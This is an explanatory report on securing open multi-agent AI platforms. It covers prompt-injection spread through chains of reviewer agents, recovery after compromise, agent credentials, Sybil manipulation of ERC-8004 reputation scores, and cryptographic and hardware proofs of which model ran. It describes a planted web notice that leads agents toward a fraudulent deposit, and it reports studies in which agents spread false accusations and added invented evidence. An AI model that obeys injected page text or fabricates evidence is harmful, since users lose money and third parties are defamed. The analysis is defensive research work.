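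These limits would have blocked the deposit, because the money was going to a stranger's account. They wouldn't stop a poisoned page from persuading the reviewers to recommend A when B was better, because buying A is within the permission. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a related defence with the same gap. The system, Baya, fixes an agent's workflow before the agent reads any untrusted page. A page can't add a payment to the workflow, but it can still influence which permitted option the agent chooses.

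Permissions also have to end when the user withdraws them. Reid and colleagues point out that in long delegation chains, a withdrawal must interrupt tasks already in progress, because a check made only at the start of a task would miss a later withdrawal. If the user shuts down the orchestrator, the agents it started may keep running.

Tracking where data came from addresses the loss of context between handoffs. Ordinary software could label everything from the comparison site as untrusted, and the wallet could refuse any payment that depends on labelled text. It is hard to keep the label when an agent rewrites what it has read. Microsoft's onboarding buddy, for example, turned a short instruction into a new questionnaire. Software could label everything an agent writes after reading an untrusted page, but that would also label every useful review. Yang and colleagues note that these systems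 work best when a monitor checks every message, but the user's orchestrator can't check the messages a reviewer sends to its own subcontractors.

A platform can also hold suspicious messages before delivery. Microsoft Research recommends this kind of quarantine, along with limits on how quickly and how many times agents can forward a message, though it didn't test these measures. In the simple model with 1.2 new compromises per agent, a limit of three handoffs would keep the average total to about 5.4 agents. Such a limit works only if the platform recognises a reworded message as the same one, and it stops useful warnings from travelling further too.

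In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the stronger isolation of OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped the attack completely. However, few or none of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls needed to break the cycle.

### Recovery after the spread has stopped

Removing the planted notice would protect future readers of the comparison site, but it wouldn't recover the user's deposit. Reviewer 1 might still have a note in its memory that policy A requires a deposit, and the orchestrator might have saved the attacker's account as a trusted payee. If Reviewer 1 had given other assistants the same advice, their users would also need to reverse a decision.

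Restarting a compromised agent may not repair it. Zhang and colleagues restarted agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the harmful instructions remained in the configuration file every time. Cleaning agents one at a time can also fail, because their contacts may compromise them again. In the team's projection for 40,000 evenly connected agents, 37–58% remained compromised even when owners cleaned half the affected agents in every cycle.

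Recovery therefore starts with finding everything that came from the original source. Yang and colleagues count copied memories, files, credentials, delegated permissions and any agents that a compromised agent started among these. The people responsible then have to withdraw the permissions, repair the stored data and check that the system is safe again. Researchers have tested recovery much less than prevention or containment.

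Each kind of damage needs a different repair. An operator can restore a memory from a backup made before the attack, but this also deletes legitimate notes added since the backup. Changing a stolen password stops the attacker from using it, but can't retrieve data the attacker has already copied. A decision has to be made again without the poisoned evidence, including evidence that reached the other reviewers indirectly.

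On an open platform, the insurance user can do only part of this. They can replace the wallet's credentials, clear the orchestrator's memory and perhaps cancel the policy. They can't inspect Reviewer 1's memory, so they have to rely on its operator to find and remove the false note.

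## Identity and reputation as grounds for trusting an unknown agent

A user who depends on Reviewer 1's operator to clean up after an attack needs to know who that operator is, and would like some reason to expect its help. The orchestrator has the same need when it first chooses a reviewer. Three different claims could support its trust:

- Continuity: this is the same agent as before.
- Accountability: a particular person or organisation answers for it.
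- Good conduct: it has behaved well in the past.

An agent can have a stable name, an accountable owner or a good record without having the other two. A dishonest reviewer can use the same name for years. A respected firm can be accountable for an agent that gives bad advice, and an agent with no known owner may have served hundreds of clients well.

### What identifiers and credentials show

A decentralised identifier is a unique string that leads to a public document containing an agent's public keys. The agent proves that it controls the identifier by signing a fresh message with the matching private key. Nobody has to issue the identifier, and its owner can replace the keys without asking an authority, as *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) points out. A valid signature is good evidence that the signer controls the same identifier as before, but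 not that the operator or the model is the same. A thief who copied the private key would pass the test, and so would the rightful operator after switching to a cheaper model.

A verifiable credential, which is a signed statement about an agent from an issuer, can support accountability. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes the issuer as a body such as a regulator or a model auditor. The agent keeps the credential and presents it on request. The orchestrator then checks that the issuer's signature is valid, that the credential belongs to this agent's identifier, and that the issuer hasn't withdrawn it.

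*AgentDID* (2026) describes how an issuer could establish who runs an agent. The issuer looks up the supposed owner in a trusted registry, or finds the owner's identifier on a website with a verified domain. It then asks the owner to sign a statement that the agent is theirs. With such a credential, the insurance user would know whom to complain to, though a complaint might have no effect in the owner's country.

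Credentials are weak evidence that an agent will behave well. An auditor could certify that a reviewer passed a test in March, but the operator may have changed it since. *AI Identity* (2026) surveys the current standards and concludes that none can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated. A reviewer with perfect credentials could still have passed on the planted notice about a deposit.

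### Missing issuers and late revocation

The main gap is the lack of a credential issuer that most people trust. Reid and colleagues note that in an open environment, no central party has the authority to require agents to carry an identity. Anyone can issue credentials, so insurer A could found an "Institute for Fair Insurance Reviews" and certify its own reviewers. The orchestrator would then have to decide whether to trust the institute, which is no easier than deciding whether to trust the reviewers.

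Project NANDA, an effort led by MIT to build a shared index of agents, lets different issuers govern separate "trust zones". Under the design in *Beyond DNS* (2025), a user's agent can restrict itself to issuers on its own list, or require at least two independent audits. This avoids relying on a single authority, but most users have no basis for drawing up such a list, and someone still has to establish that the auditors are independent.

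Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because the issuer's signature remains mathematically valid after the issuer withdraws it. The issuer can publish a status list for the orchestrator to check each time, or make credentials expire quickly. Singh and colleagues report that NANDA's credentials often last less than five minutes, so a thief couldn't use a stolen one for long after the issuer stopped renewing it. But an agent that runs all day would need at least 288 renewals, and an outage at the issuer would leave honest agents without credentials. Both methods also depend on someone noticing the problem and telling the issuer.

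### The Sybil attack

John Douceur of Microsoft named the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, in a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, strangers can show that they are separate only by using resources that one party couldn't supply alone. For example, a network could require every member to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member could still pass as ten members. If members could solve their puzzles at different times, the attacker could reuse one computer for any number of identities.

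Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve this. Once the attacker controls enough members to get a new one admitted, those members can vouch for as many more as the attacker wants.

Endorsement counts become less reliable as identities get cheaper. If an identity costs one cent, an attacker can outvote 1,000 honest endorsers for about $10. Cheap identities also let a cheat return under a new name, so a cautious system has to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, almost as badly as known cheats.

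Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that launched on 28 January 2026, shows that agents on a platform can far outnumber the people who own them. Within days of the launch, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program because the site didn't limit the rate of registration. The number of people may have been even lower than 17,000, since one person could have had several owner accounts.

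The exposed keys would also have let an attacker post as any agent on the site, including those with the highest ratings. Continuity, accountability and evidence of good conduct therefore failed together. Moltbook fixed the vulnerability within hours and later added a puzzle to keep humans out. The puzzle tests whether a poster has access to an AI model, so it can't show whether a hundred agents belong to one owner or to a hundred. By June, the site listed 2.9 million agents and described about 207,000 of them as human-verified.

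### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 is an attempt to record agents' identities and reputations without a central operator. It uses blockchains, public records that many computers maintain together. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and it works in five steps:

1. An owner enters an agent in the identity registry. This creates a numbered digital token, which can point to a file with the agent's description and addresses, such as the location of its A2A card.
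2. A possible client looks up the agent's reviews in the reputation registry.
3. The agent does the job and receives any payment outside the registries. Many agents use x402, a standard for small automatic payments.
4. The client posts a review, which consists of a number, optional labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to evidence.
5. For riskier work, independent checkers can record their findings in a validation registry, though nobody had launched this on the three blockchains discussed below by May 2026.

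Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, anyone with a blockchain account, or wallet, can review an agent, except its owner and authorised operators. An earlier draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer, but the version in use has neither restriction. The draft warned that Sybil attacks would still be possible, and an agent could have refused to authorise clients who seemed unhappy. The standard's designers expected other services to filter the reviews, so they never presented the raw average as a reliable score.

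Owners can sell the tokens, but the reviews stay attached to the agent's number, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation that someone else earned. The registry would show the sale, but an orchestrator that read only the score would miss it.

### Measurements on three blockchains

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) draws on every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026. It also uses the linked files and measurements of fees and payments.

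| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
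| Rated agents with no review left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

About 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents declared a service in a valid file. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found only 310 valid agent cards on ordinary websites, although many of the services declared by registered agents were just web pages. The abstract calls these services "live", but the count covers declared services, so fewer may have worked. Some empty registrations may be legitimate reservations for later use.

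Many reviewers, human or automated, rated agents that a client could hardly have used. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a registration file when the study ended. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses. The others may have used free agents or paid in another way, but readers can't use the registry to distinguish such reviewers from those who never used the agent.

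Even honest reviews would be hard to average, because the registry accepts ratings, response times and revenue in dollars in the same field. Some reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others used it for scores out of 100. If one satisfied client gave 4 out of 5 and another gave 86 out of 100, the average would be 45.

Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between agents' scores on BNB Smart Chain and Base among the 159 agents with reviews on both. If the scores measured quality, an agent rated highly on one blockchain should tend to do well on the other.

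### How reliable the Sybil count is

Xiong and colleagues flagged Sybils by tracing the first funds each reviewer's wallet received, which it needed to pay transaction fees. They counted reviewers as Sybils if their first funds came from the same wallet, directly or through intermediaries. They give no error rate for this method.

Shared funding can have innocent explanations. A currency exchange may be the first to send money to thousands of unrelated customers, and a platform may pay its users' fees. On Base, 668 reviews cited real payments into an account that one marketplace uses to hold clients' money. At least 600 of these reviews came from flagged reviewers. These reviewers may have paid for jobs to make fake reviews look convincing, but some may have been real customers flagged by mistake.

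The results for BNB Smart Chain depend heavily on one group of 20 wallets with a common funder, which wrote 21,863 reviews, or 74% of the total. If the wallets belonged to 20 unrelated people, the share of reviews from Sybils would fall from 96% to 22%. Unrelated owners seem unlikely, since 73% of the group's scores were exactly 70 and it posted 6,295 reviews on its busiest day. The group could be an honest rating service that uses 20 wallets, but its reviews would still represent one opinion. Flagged reviews on that blockchain tended to lower agents' scores, so not all of them were advertising.

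The share of agents left without a valid review is especially sensitive to wrongly flagged reviews, because an agent needs only one genuine review to be excluded from that share. If an agent has four reviews, all flagged, and each has an independent 20% chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. In practice, the errors would come in groups, because clearing one funder would clear all the reviewers linked to it.

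The method can also miss Sybils. It excludes wallets that received their first money from a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. One operator on Base used such a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets made no transactions after that. An attacker who funded every wallet from a different source could also avoid the main count.

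These errors could change the percentages a lot. The reviews would still be poor evidence for an orchestrator because they lack proof, use inconsistent scales and cost little to post, no matter who the Sybils are.

### How a few fake reviews change a score

Suppose Reviewer 1 has ten honest reviews with an average of 60 out of 100. Its owner, who sells policy A, wants the average to reach 90. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, one more review can move the average to a target τ if its value is

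v = (n + 1)τ − nm

Here v is 11 × 90 − 10 × 60, or 390. ERC-8004 has no upper limit near 100, so the registry would accept this score. An orchestrator could protect itself by treating every score above 100 as 100. The owner would then need k perfect scores, where

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

This gives 10 × 30 / 10, or 30 reviews, which would cost about eight cents on Base. Most real agents would need fewer. Xiong and colleagues found that one more score of 100 was enough to raise the median agent to 90 on each blockchain, because most agents have few reviews.

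They recommend using the median or an average that ignores extreme scores. A median would resist the score of 390, but it can be easier than an average to manipulate with many ordinary-looking reviews. If all ten honest clients gave a score of 60, 11 perfect scores would form a majority and raise the median to 100. The median therefore needs a limit on each party's influence, which Xiong and colleagues also recommend.

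Faking reviews costs more if a review counts only when it is backed by a payment or linked to a verified owner. In this table, each job costs $5, the marketplace keeps 10%, and the owner can pay strangers $20 each to lend their verified identities.

| Rule for counting reviews | What Reviewer 1's owner needs | Approximate cost on Base |
|---|---|---|
| Any score from any wallet | 1 review of 390 | $0.003 |
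| Scores limited to 100 | 30 reviews | $0.08 |
| Limited scores, with a $5 purchase behind each | 30 purchases from its own agent | $15 |
| Limited scores, with one review per verified owner | 30 people who lend their identities | $600 |

The purchases cost only $15 because the seller is paying itself and loses just the marketplace's fee. Proof of payment protects better against smears. To lower the average of a competitor with ten reviews from 90 to 50, the seller would need to give eight scores of zero. At $5 per purchase, that would cost $40, most of which would go to the competitor.

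The registry would have to verify the payment itself, because a reviewer can now write anything in the payment field. It would also have to match the payment to the agent. Xiong and colleagues often couldn't do this, since several agents may share a wallet and marketplaces may pool clients' money.

Whether $15 or $600 is enough depends on how much the seller can gain. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received only $0.70, but that was 259 times the cost of a fake review. An insurance seller could earn far more than $0.70 from one misled customer.

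### Praise travels more easily than complaints

Reputation systems also depend on agents' reports about one another. Project NANDA plans to publish signals such as accuracy, timeliness and the number of incidents for each agent. Reid and colleagues point out that the agents whose reports produce these signals can also inflate or poison them, and that no operator is responsible for the resulting score. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) leaves outside services to calculate reputation scores.

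Reports may be biased even when nobody is cheating. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents gossiped about their partners and used what they heard to decide whom to deal with. The agents preferred to share positive gossip. They judged the credibility of gossip partly by how many times it had come up, which would help an attacker who can repeat a claim through many identities.

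When clients report good experiences more often than bad ones, good and bad agents look more alike. For example, suppose clients report 90% of their good experiences but only 30% of their bad ones. An agent that does well 80% of the time would appear to succeed in 92% of reported cases, and one that does well half the time would appear to succeed in 75%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17. An absence of complaints would also be weak evidence of good conduct.

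The simulation is limited evidence about deployed agents. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) notes that the simulation relied on having some altruistic agents from the start, and self-interested agents might gossip differently. An analysis of ERC-8004 data, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that agents rarely reviewed one another, so there is little real behaviour to compare with the simulation.

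Agents can also spread criticism quickly when someone pushes them to. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posed as an agent's owner, invented an emergency and told the agent to warn others about a named person. The agent emailed the false accusation to its entire mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook. In Microsoft's tests, agents added invented evidence to a false accusation. A complaint system therefore has to make honest criticism easier without letting impostors use false complaints to damage competitors.

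### Remedies, privacy and open entry

Linking agents to their owners would let the orchestrator count three reviewers with the same owner as one source. The orchestrator would have to decide what counts as one owner, because the seller of policy A could register three companies as well as three domain names. A crude rule could also group unrelated owners together. The platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses, so a rule that treated agents with a shared origin as having one owner could count Nookplot's customers as a single owner.

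Public links to owners would also expose people, since payment-backed reviews let anyone who knows a user's wallet see which agents that user has hired. Verifiable credentials can reduce this exposure through selective disclosure, which lets the holder reveal one fact and hide the rest. A reviewer could prove that a licensed broker is responsible for it without naming the broker. The user would then need someone else to reveal the name after a complaint, and whoever kept those names would hold valuable private data.

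Deposits can discourage cheating without anyone needing to know who an agent is. A participant in the online discussion of *ERC-8004* proposed that every agent pay a deposit when it registers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers pay one, which they would lose after a successful dispute. If a cheat has a 10% chance of losing a $100 deposit, the expected penalty is $10, so the deposit deters only frauds worth less than that. Larger deposits deter more fraud but exclude developers who can't afford them, while a rich attacker can still pay for many identities. Someone also has to judge the disputes. A fair judgment of insurance advice might have to wait years for a claim, and the deposit would be locked up until then.

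Proof of personhood aims to show that each account belongs to a different living human, ideally without revealing who that human is. The World project, for example, scans people's irises to stop anyone from enrolling twice. If reviews counted once per person, the owners of Moltbook's 1.5 million agents would have at most 17,000 votes. But people can't replace their irises if the scan data leaks, and those who can't reach a scanner, or refuse to use one, can't vote. People can also sell or lend their credentials, as in the $600 example. Proof of personhood also doesn't show that a reviewer has used the agent or knows anything about insurance.

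Behavioural detection leaves entry open to everyone and looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. Besides shared funding, Xiong and colleagues looked for repeated labels, identical scores and reviewers that kept rating the same agent, including one on Base that had rated a single agent 1,181 times. Detection requires permanent public histories that anyone can link together, which reduces privacy. It also gets harder once attackers know the rules, because they can vary their scores, spread out their reviews and fund each wallet separately. Stricter filters would catch more attackers, but would also discard more reviews from real customers who joined through the same exchange or platform.

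## What cryptographic and hardware proofs show about an agent's work

Reputation records describe an agent's past jobs, but the insurance user also needs to know what each operator ran for the current job. An operator may have quietly switched to a cheaper model, changed the agent's prompt or disconnected the premium database listed on the agent's card.

### Looking for a substitute in the text

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes two likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, and a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. Quality can also drop by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a software bug that degraded Anthropic's service for weeks before anyone detected it.

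*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that uses only the replies. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model to calculate each reply's surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the reply is under that model. Honest providers choose different settings, which shift the surprisal of all their replies together, so the test first corrects for this shift. It then counts the replies whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations above the expected level.

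The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 honest services. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of 200 replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But under ordinary user settings, the test never detected one older Qwen model at that share, and detected it only 7% of the time when the model wrote a quarter of the replies.

This test is little help to the insurance user, who has only one reply from each reviewer, not the 200 the test uses. It also requires the advertised model's weights (the numbers that define it), which many companies keep secret. The test accepts a provider's default prompt as a legitimate difference, so it could miss an instruction to favour insurer A hidden in that prompt.

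Stronger evidence has to come from the operator or its machine. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares several ways to provide it, including the last three in this table.

| Method | Inputs to the check | What a successful check shows | Whom or what the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log | The operator's records, and a fingerprint of them held by someone else | Nobody has changed the records since sharing the fingerprint | The operator, to record events truthfully |
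| Repeated computation | The model, prompt, settings and recorded tool results | A second run gives a matching reply | At least one honest checker |
| Hardware attestation | A report signed by the chip, and the fingerprint of approved software | A genuine chip loaded that software | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever guards the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A fingerprint of the model, the input, the reply and the proof | The reply follows from that model and input | The mathematics and the checking software |

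### Tamper-evident logs

An operator can record each prompt, tool result and reply in a log that it can't later edit without detection. Its software gives every entry a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same string. After the job, the operator signs the latest fingerprint and sends it to the user. If the operator later changes the second entry, every fingerprint from that entry on changes, so the last one no longer matches the user's copy.

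The user can check one entry without seeing the others if the software builds a Merkle tree, hashing the fingerprints in pairs and then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. In a log of a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough to connect any entry to that final hash. An operator could therefore disclose what its agent read in policy A without revealing other clients' business.

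These logs need little storage or computing time. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), each link in a similar chain takes 32 bytes and about 0.2 milliseconds. But the log preserves only what the operator wrote. The operator could record the advertised model while running another, leave out a tool call, or show different logs to different users, who would notice only if they compared fingerprints. If the user complains after a flood, the log would stop Reviewer 1's operator from rewriting its reply, but wouldn't show whether the original record was true.

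### Repeating the computation

A second party can repeat the work instead of trusting the operator's record:

1. The operator pays a deposit and returns each reply with a record of the model, prompt, settings and random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.
2. A checker with the same model runs some of the jobs again.
3. If a result differs, other checkers repeat the job. If they confirm the mismatch, the operator loses the deposit.

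As with the deposits proposed for ERC-8004, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating. If checkers repeat 1% of jobs and detect every cheat among them, a substitution that saves two cents requires a deposit above $2. But if insurer A pays the operator $50 for each misled customer, the deposit has to exceed $5,000.

The main technical difficulty is that honest runs can also produce different outputs. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c may not exactly equal a + (b + c). A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling, and the tiny difference can change a word and then everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the likeliest next token.

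*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that resolves disputes by comparing repeated runs, so honest runs must match in every bit. *Vosti* (2026) proposes defining this property as producing identical scores for the possible next tokens in every run with the same model, set-up, prompt and random state. The paper reports that commonly used software could break this rule when grouping requests differently or reusing earlier work. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that offers repeatability only to users who request it. The system generates text in the usual way, checks it with a repeatable computation, and goes back to correct any mismatch.

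Karvonen and colleagues instead tolerate small differences. The operator and checker use the same random seed, and more than 98% of tokens matched in their tests. Where a token differs, the checker measures how far the operator's token scored below the one the checker would have chosen. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method almost perfectly identified models stored at 4-bit precision from 300 tokens. Subtler changes often took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, for one model when the honest runs came from different types of graphics processor.

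An operator can also send compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activity. Checking these fingerprints revealed 4-bit models from only two tokens. But the fingerprints don't show that the model wrote the text. The operator could write "buy policy A" itself, run the advertised model over that sentence, and send the genuine fingerprints that result.

Checkers who rerun an agent's work need the model, and they see the user's documents unless someone removes the private details. Because a repeated web search may return different results, they have to use the operator's record of what the original search returned. If their reply matches the agent's, that doesn't show that the record was true.

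### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a chip report which software it loaded, so nobody has to repeat the work:

1. The operator loads the agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine. The chip encrypts its memory so that the operator's other software can't read it.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
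3. The user's orchestrator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
4. If both checks pass, the orchestrator sends the policies and the user's details in encrypted form.

Large models also need graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor each supply a signed report. The graphics processor releases the session keys only after the reports pass verification. The set-up protects prompts, replies and model weights on both processors and on the connection between them.

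Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, and it can run much larger models than cryptographic proofs can easily handle. But someone has to decide which software to approve. In Anthropic's design for confidential inference, the keyserver that releases the decryption keys also determines which software is approved. The company is exploring designs in which outside parties check the software and run their own keyservers. If nobody independent has read the reviewer's code, a matching fingerprint shows only that the operator hasn't changed it.

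### Attacks on trusted hardware

Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that someone with physical access to the machine can break this protection. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both place a device between the memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail infers secrets from the encrypted data, while Battering RAM makes several memory addresses point to the same location. Both exploit encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. A full fix requires new hardware.

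*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies Intel's attestations. An attacker with that key could sign a report for software that never ran in a protected environment. The paper also demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. This attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys, so a compromised machine could appear fully updated.

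AMD and Intel both responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD has introduced mitigations for some of the memory weaknesses, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Researchers also often exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider. One example is *PAL*M* (2026), which uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware to attest to properties of AI models.

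A guarded data centre makes these attacks harder. The insurance user faces more risk if the operator keeps the server in its own office, because the suspected party then has physical access to it. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their machines, but the user would still have to decide which organisations to trust.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights. It replaces trust in a chip with mathematics:

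1. The operator publishes a commitment to the model, a fingerprint that prevents it from changing the weights later.
2. The user sends the input, and the operator runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.
3. The operator's software expresses the run as a large set of equations and looks up the more complicated functions in fixed tables.
4. It produces a proof that all the equations hold and that the weights match the commitment.
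5. The user's software checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the reply.

Most of a language model's computation is adding up products, and many systems prove these sums with the sumcheck protocol. For example, suppose f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and the operator claims that the four values of f where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

The operator first sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is 5x + 3. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 11, then picks a random number, say 4. Since g(4) = 23, the operator now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 23. It sends k(y) = f(4, y), which is 8 + 7y, and the checker confirms that k(0) + k(1) = 23. The checker picks another random number, say 10, and calculates f(4, 10) itself. The answer is 78, which matches k(10).

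If the true total is 11 and the operator claims 12, it must send a line other than 5x + 3. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so at a number chosen at random from a huge range, the operator's line will almost certainly have the wrong value. The operator must then defend that value, and the last calculation exposes the false claim. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds, so checking it is far quicker than adding it up.

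### What proofs cost in 2026

*Toward Web 4.0*, published in May 2026, reported that the most capable system took about 15 minutes to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model. By November, researchers had measured proving times for much larger models. The figures for zkLLM and Attestable come from Xia and colleagues, and those for Sable and FlashProve come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

| System | Model size (parameters) | Time per 1,000 tokens | Hardware |
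|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 392 seconds | NVIDIA A100 |
| Sable | 32 billion | 23 seconds | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 19 seconds | NVIDIA H100 |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 9 seconds | NVIDIA H100 |

These systems prove different things, so the table isn't a ranking. FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights, and its model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, each proof covers one new token. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg, who developed the competing system Sable, says that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as valid. An operator could therefore cut "A is cheaper, but it excludes flood damage" to "A is cheaper" and still supply a valid proof.

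Researchers have also prepared larger models for proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Converting it to whole numbers increased its size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes.

Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. Proofs for three insurance reviews of that length would cost about 19 cents, total about 400 megabytes, and take almost a minute to check on one processor core. That is affordable for an insurance decision, but agents call their models repeatedly, and 20 such calls per reviewer would take about half an hour to prove on one graphics processor. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Its proofs leak information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal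 a secret model's weights.

The whole-number model also differs from the original in its output. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text, and it scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge exam, compared with 83.2% for the original. The operator has to serve this slightly weaker version to customers because the proof doesn't apply to the original.

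Checking a proof can take longer than repeating the work. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), proving one block of a model took 41 seconds and checking the proof took 0.21 seconds, while running the block again took 0.09 seconds. A checker that already has the model may therefore do better to rerun it. Proofs are more useful to people who don't have the model or the hardware to run it.

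### Checking only a sample

Checking a random part of the work takes much less time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree and reveals only a few, chosen at random. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds.

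Sampling is more likely to catch an agent that cheats habitually than one that cheats once. If each check had a 5% chance of exposing a cheat, an agent that cheated on 100 checked jobs would be caught 99.4% of the time, but a user with one job would have only a 5% chance of catching it.

The chance of catching an operator who cheats also depends on the kind of cheating. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for randomly chosen layers, the stages through which a model processes text, and includes one run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. If an operator substituted a completely different model, it would probably fail the check at any layer. But if the operator altered one layer out of 80 and the checker examined eight, the operator would escape detection 90% of the time.

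### Three valid proofs and one bad recommendation

Suppose all three reviewers recommend policy A and supply valid proofs that their advertised models produced the replies from the stated inputs. The user would have good evidence that nobody had substituted a cheaper model, but A could still be the wrong choice.

The model's inputs could be false. If Reviewer 1 read an outdated premium on a comparison site, a proof would confirm only that the model had processed that premium correctly. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes BAID, a system that can prove a response came from a particular outside service. This would stop a reviewer from inventing a web page, but the page could still be inaccurate.

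The prompt could be biased. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes hidden prompts among the things that customers of closed models can't verify, and proposes proofs that keep those prompts secret. Such a proof would let the user confirm that the operator used the prompt it had committed to, but the proof would still be valid if that prompt included an instruction to prefer insurer A. To find the bias, the user or an auditor the user trusts would have to read the prompt.

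The reviewers might not be independent. Identical model commitments would show that they shared a model, which A2A doesn't reveal. But different commitments are weak evidence of independence, because changing a single weight changes the commitment. The seller of A could run three slightly different models and honestly prove each run.

The advice could also be wrong. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a model can run correctly and still produce a confident falsehood. If the model misreads the flood exclusion, a proof shows only that this model produced the advice.

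### Linking the proofs

Separate proofs for three replies don't prove that the joint decision was reached correctly. All three proofs would still be valid if one reviewer had received an old version of policy B, if the orchestrator had asked ten reviewers and reported only the three that preferred A, or if it had changed a recommendation before counting it.

The proofs need a shared reference to the task. The orchestrator could calculate

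c₀ = H(task number, policy A, policy B, the user's question)

and require every proof to use the documents behind c₀. Each reviewer would then sign a fingerprint of c₀ and its reply:

cᵢ = H(c₀, replyᵢ)

The final step has to use the exact replies behind c₁, c₂ and c₃. If that step is a vote, the user's software can recount it. If a model writes the final recommendation, that model's run needs its own proof, with the three replies as inputs. The orchestrator also has to commit to the list of reviewers before it receives their answers, or it could leave out reviewers that prefer B.

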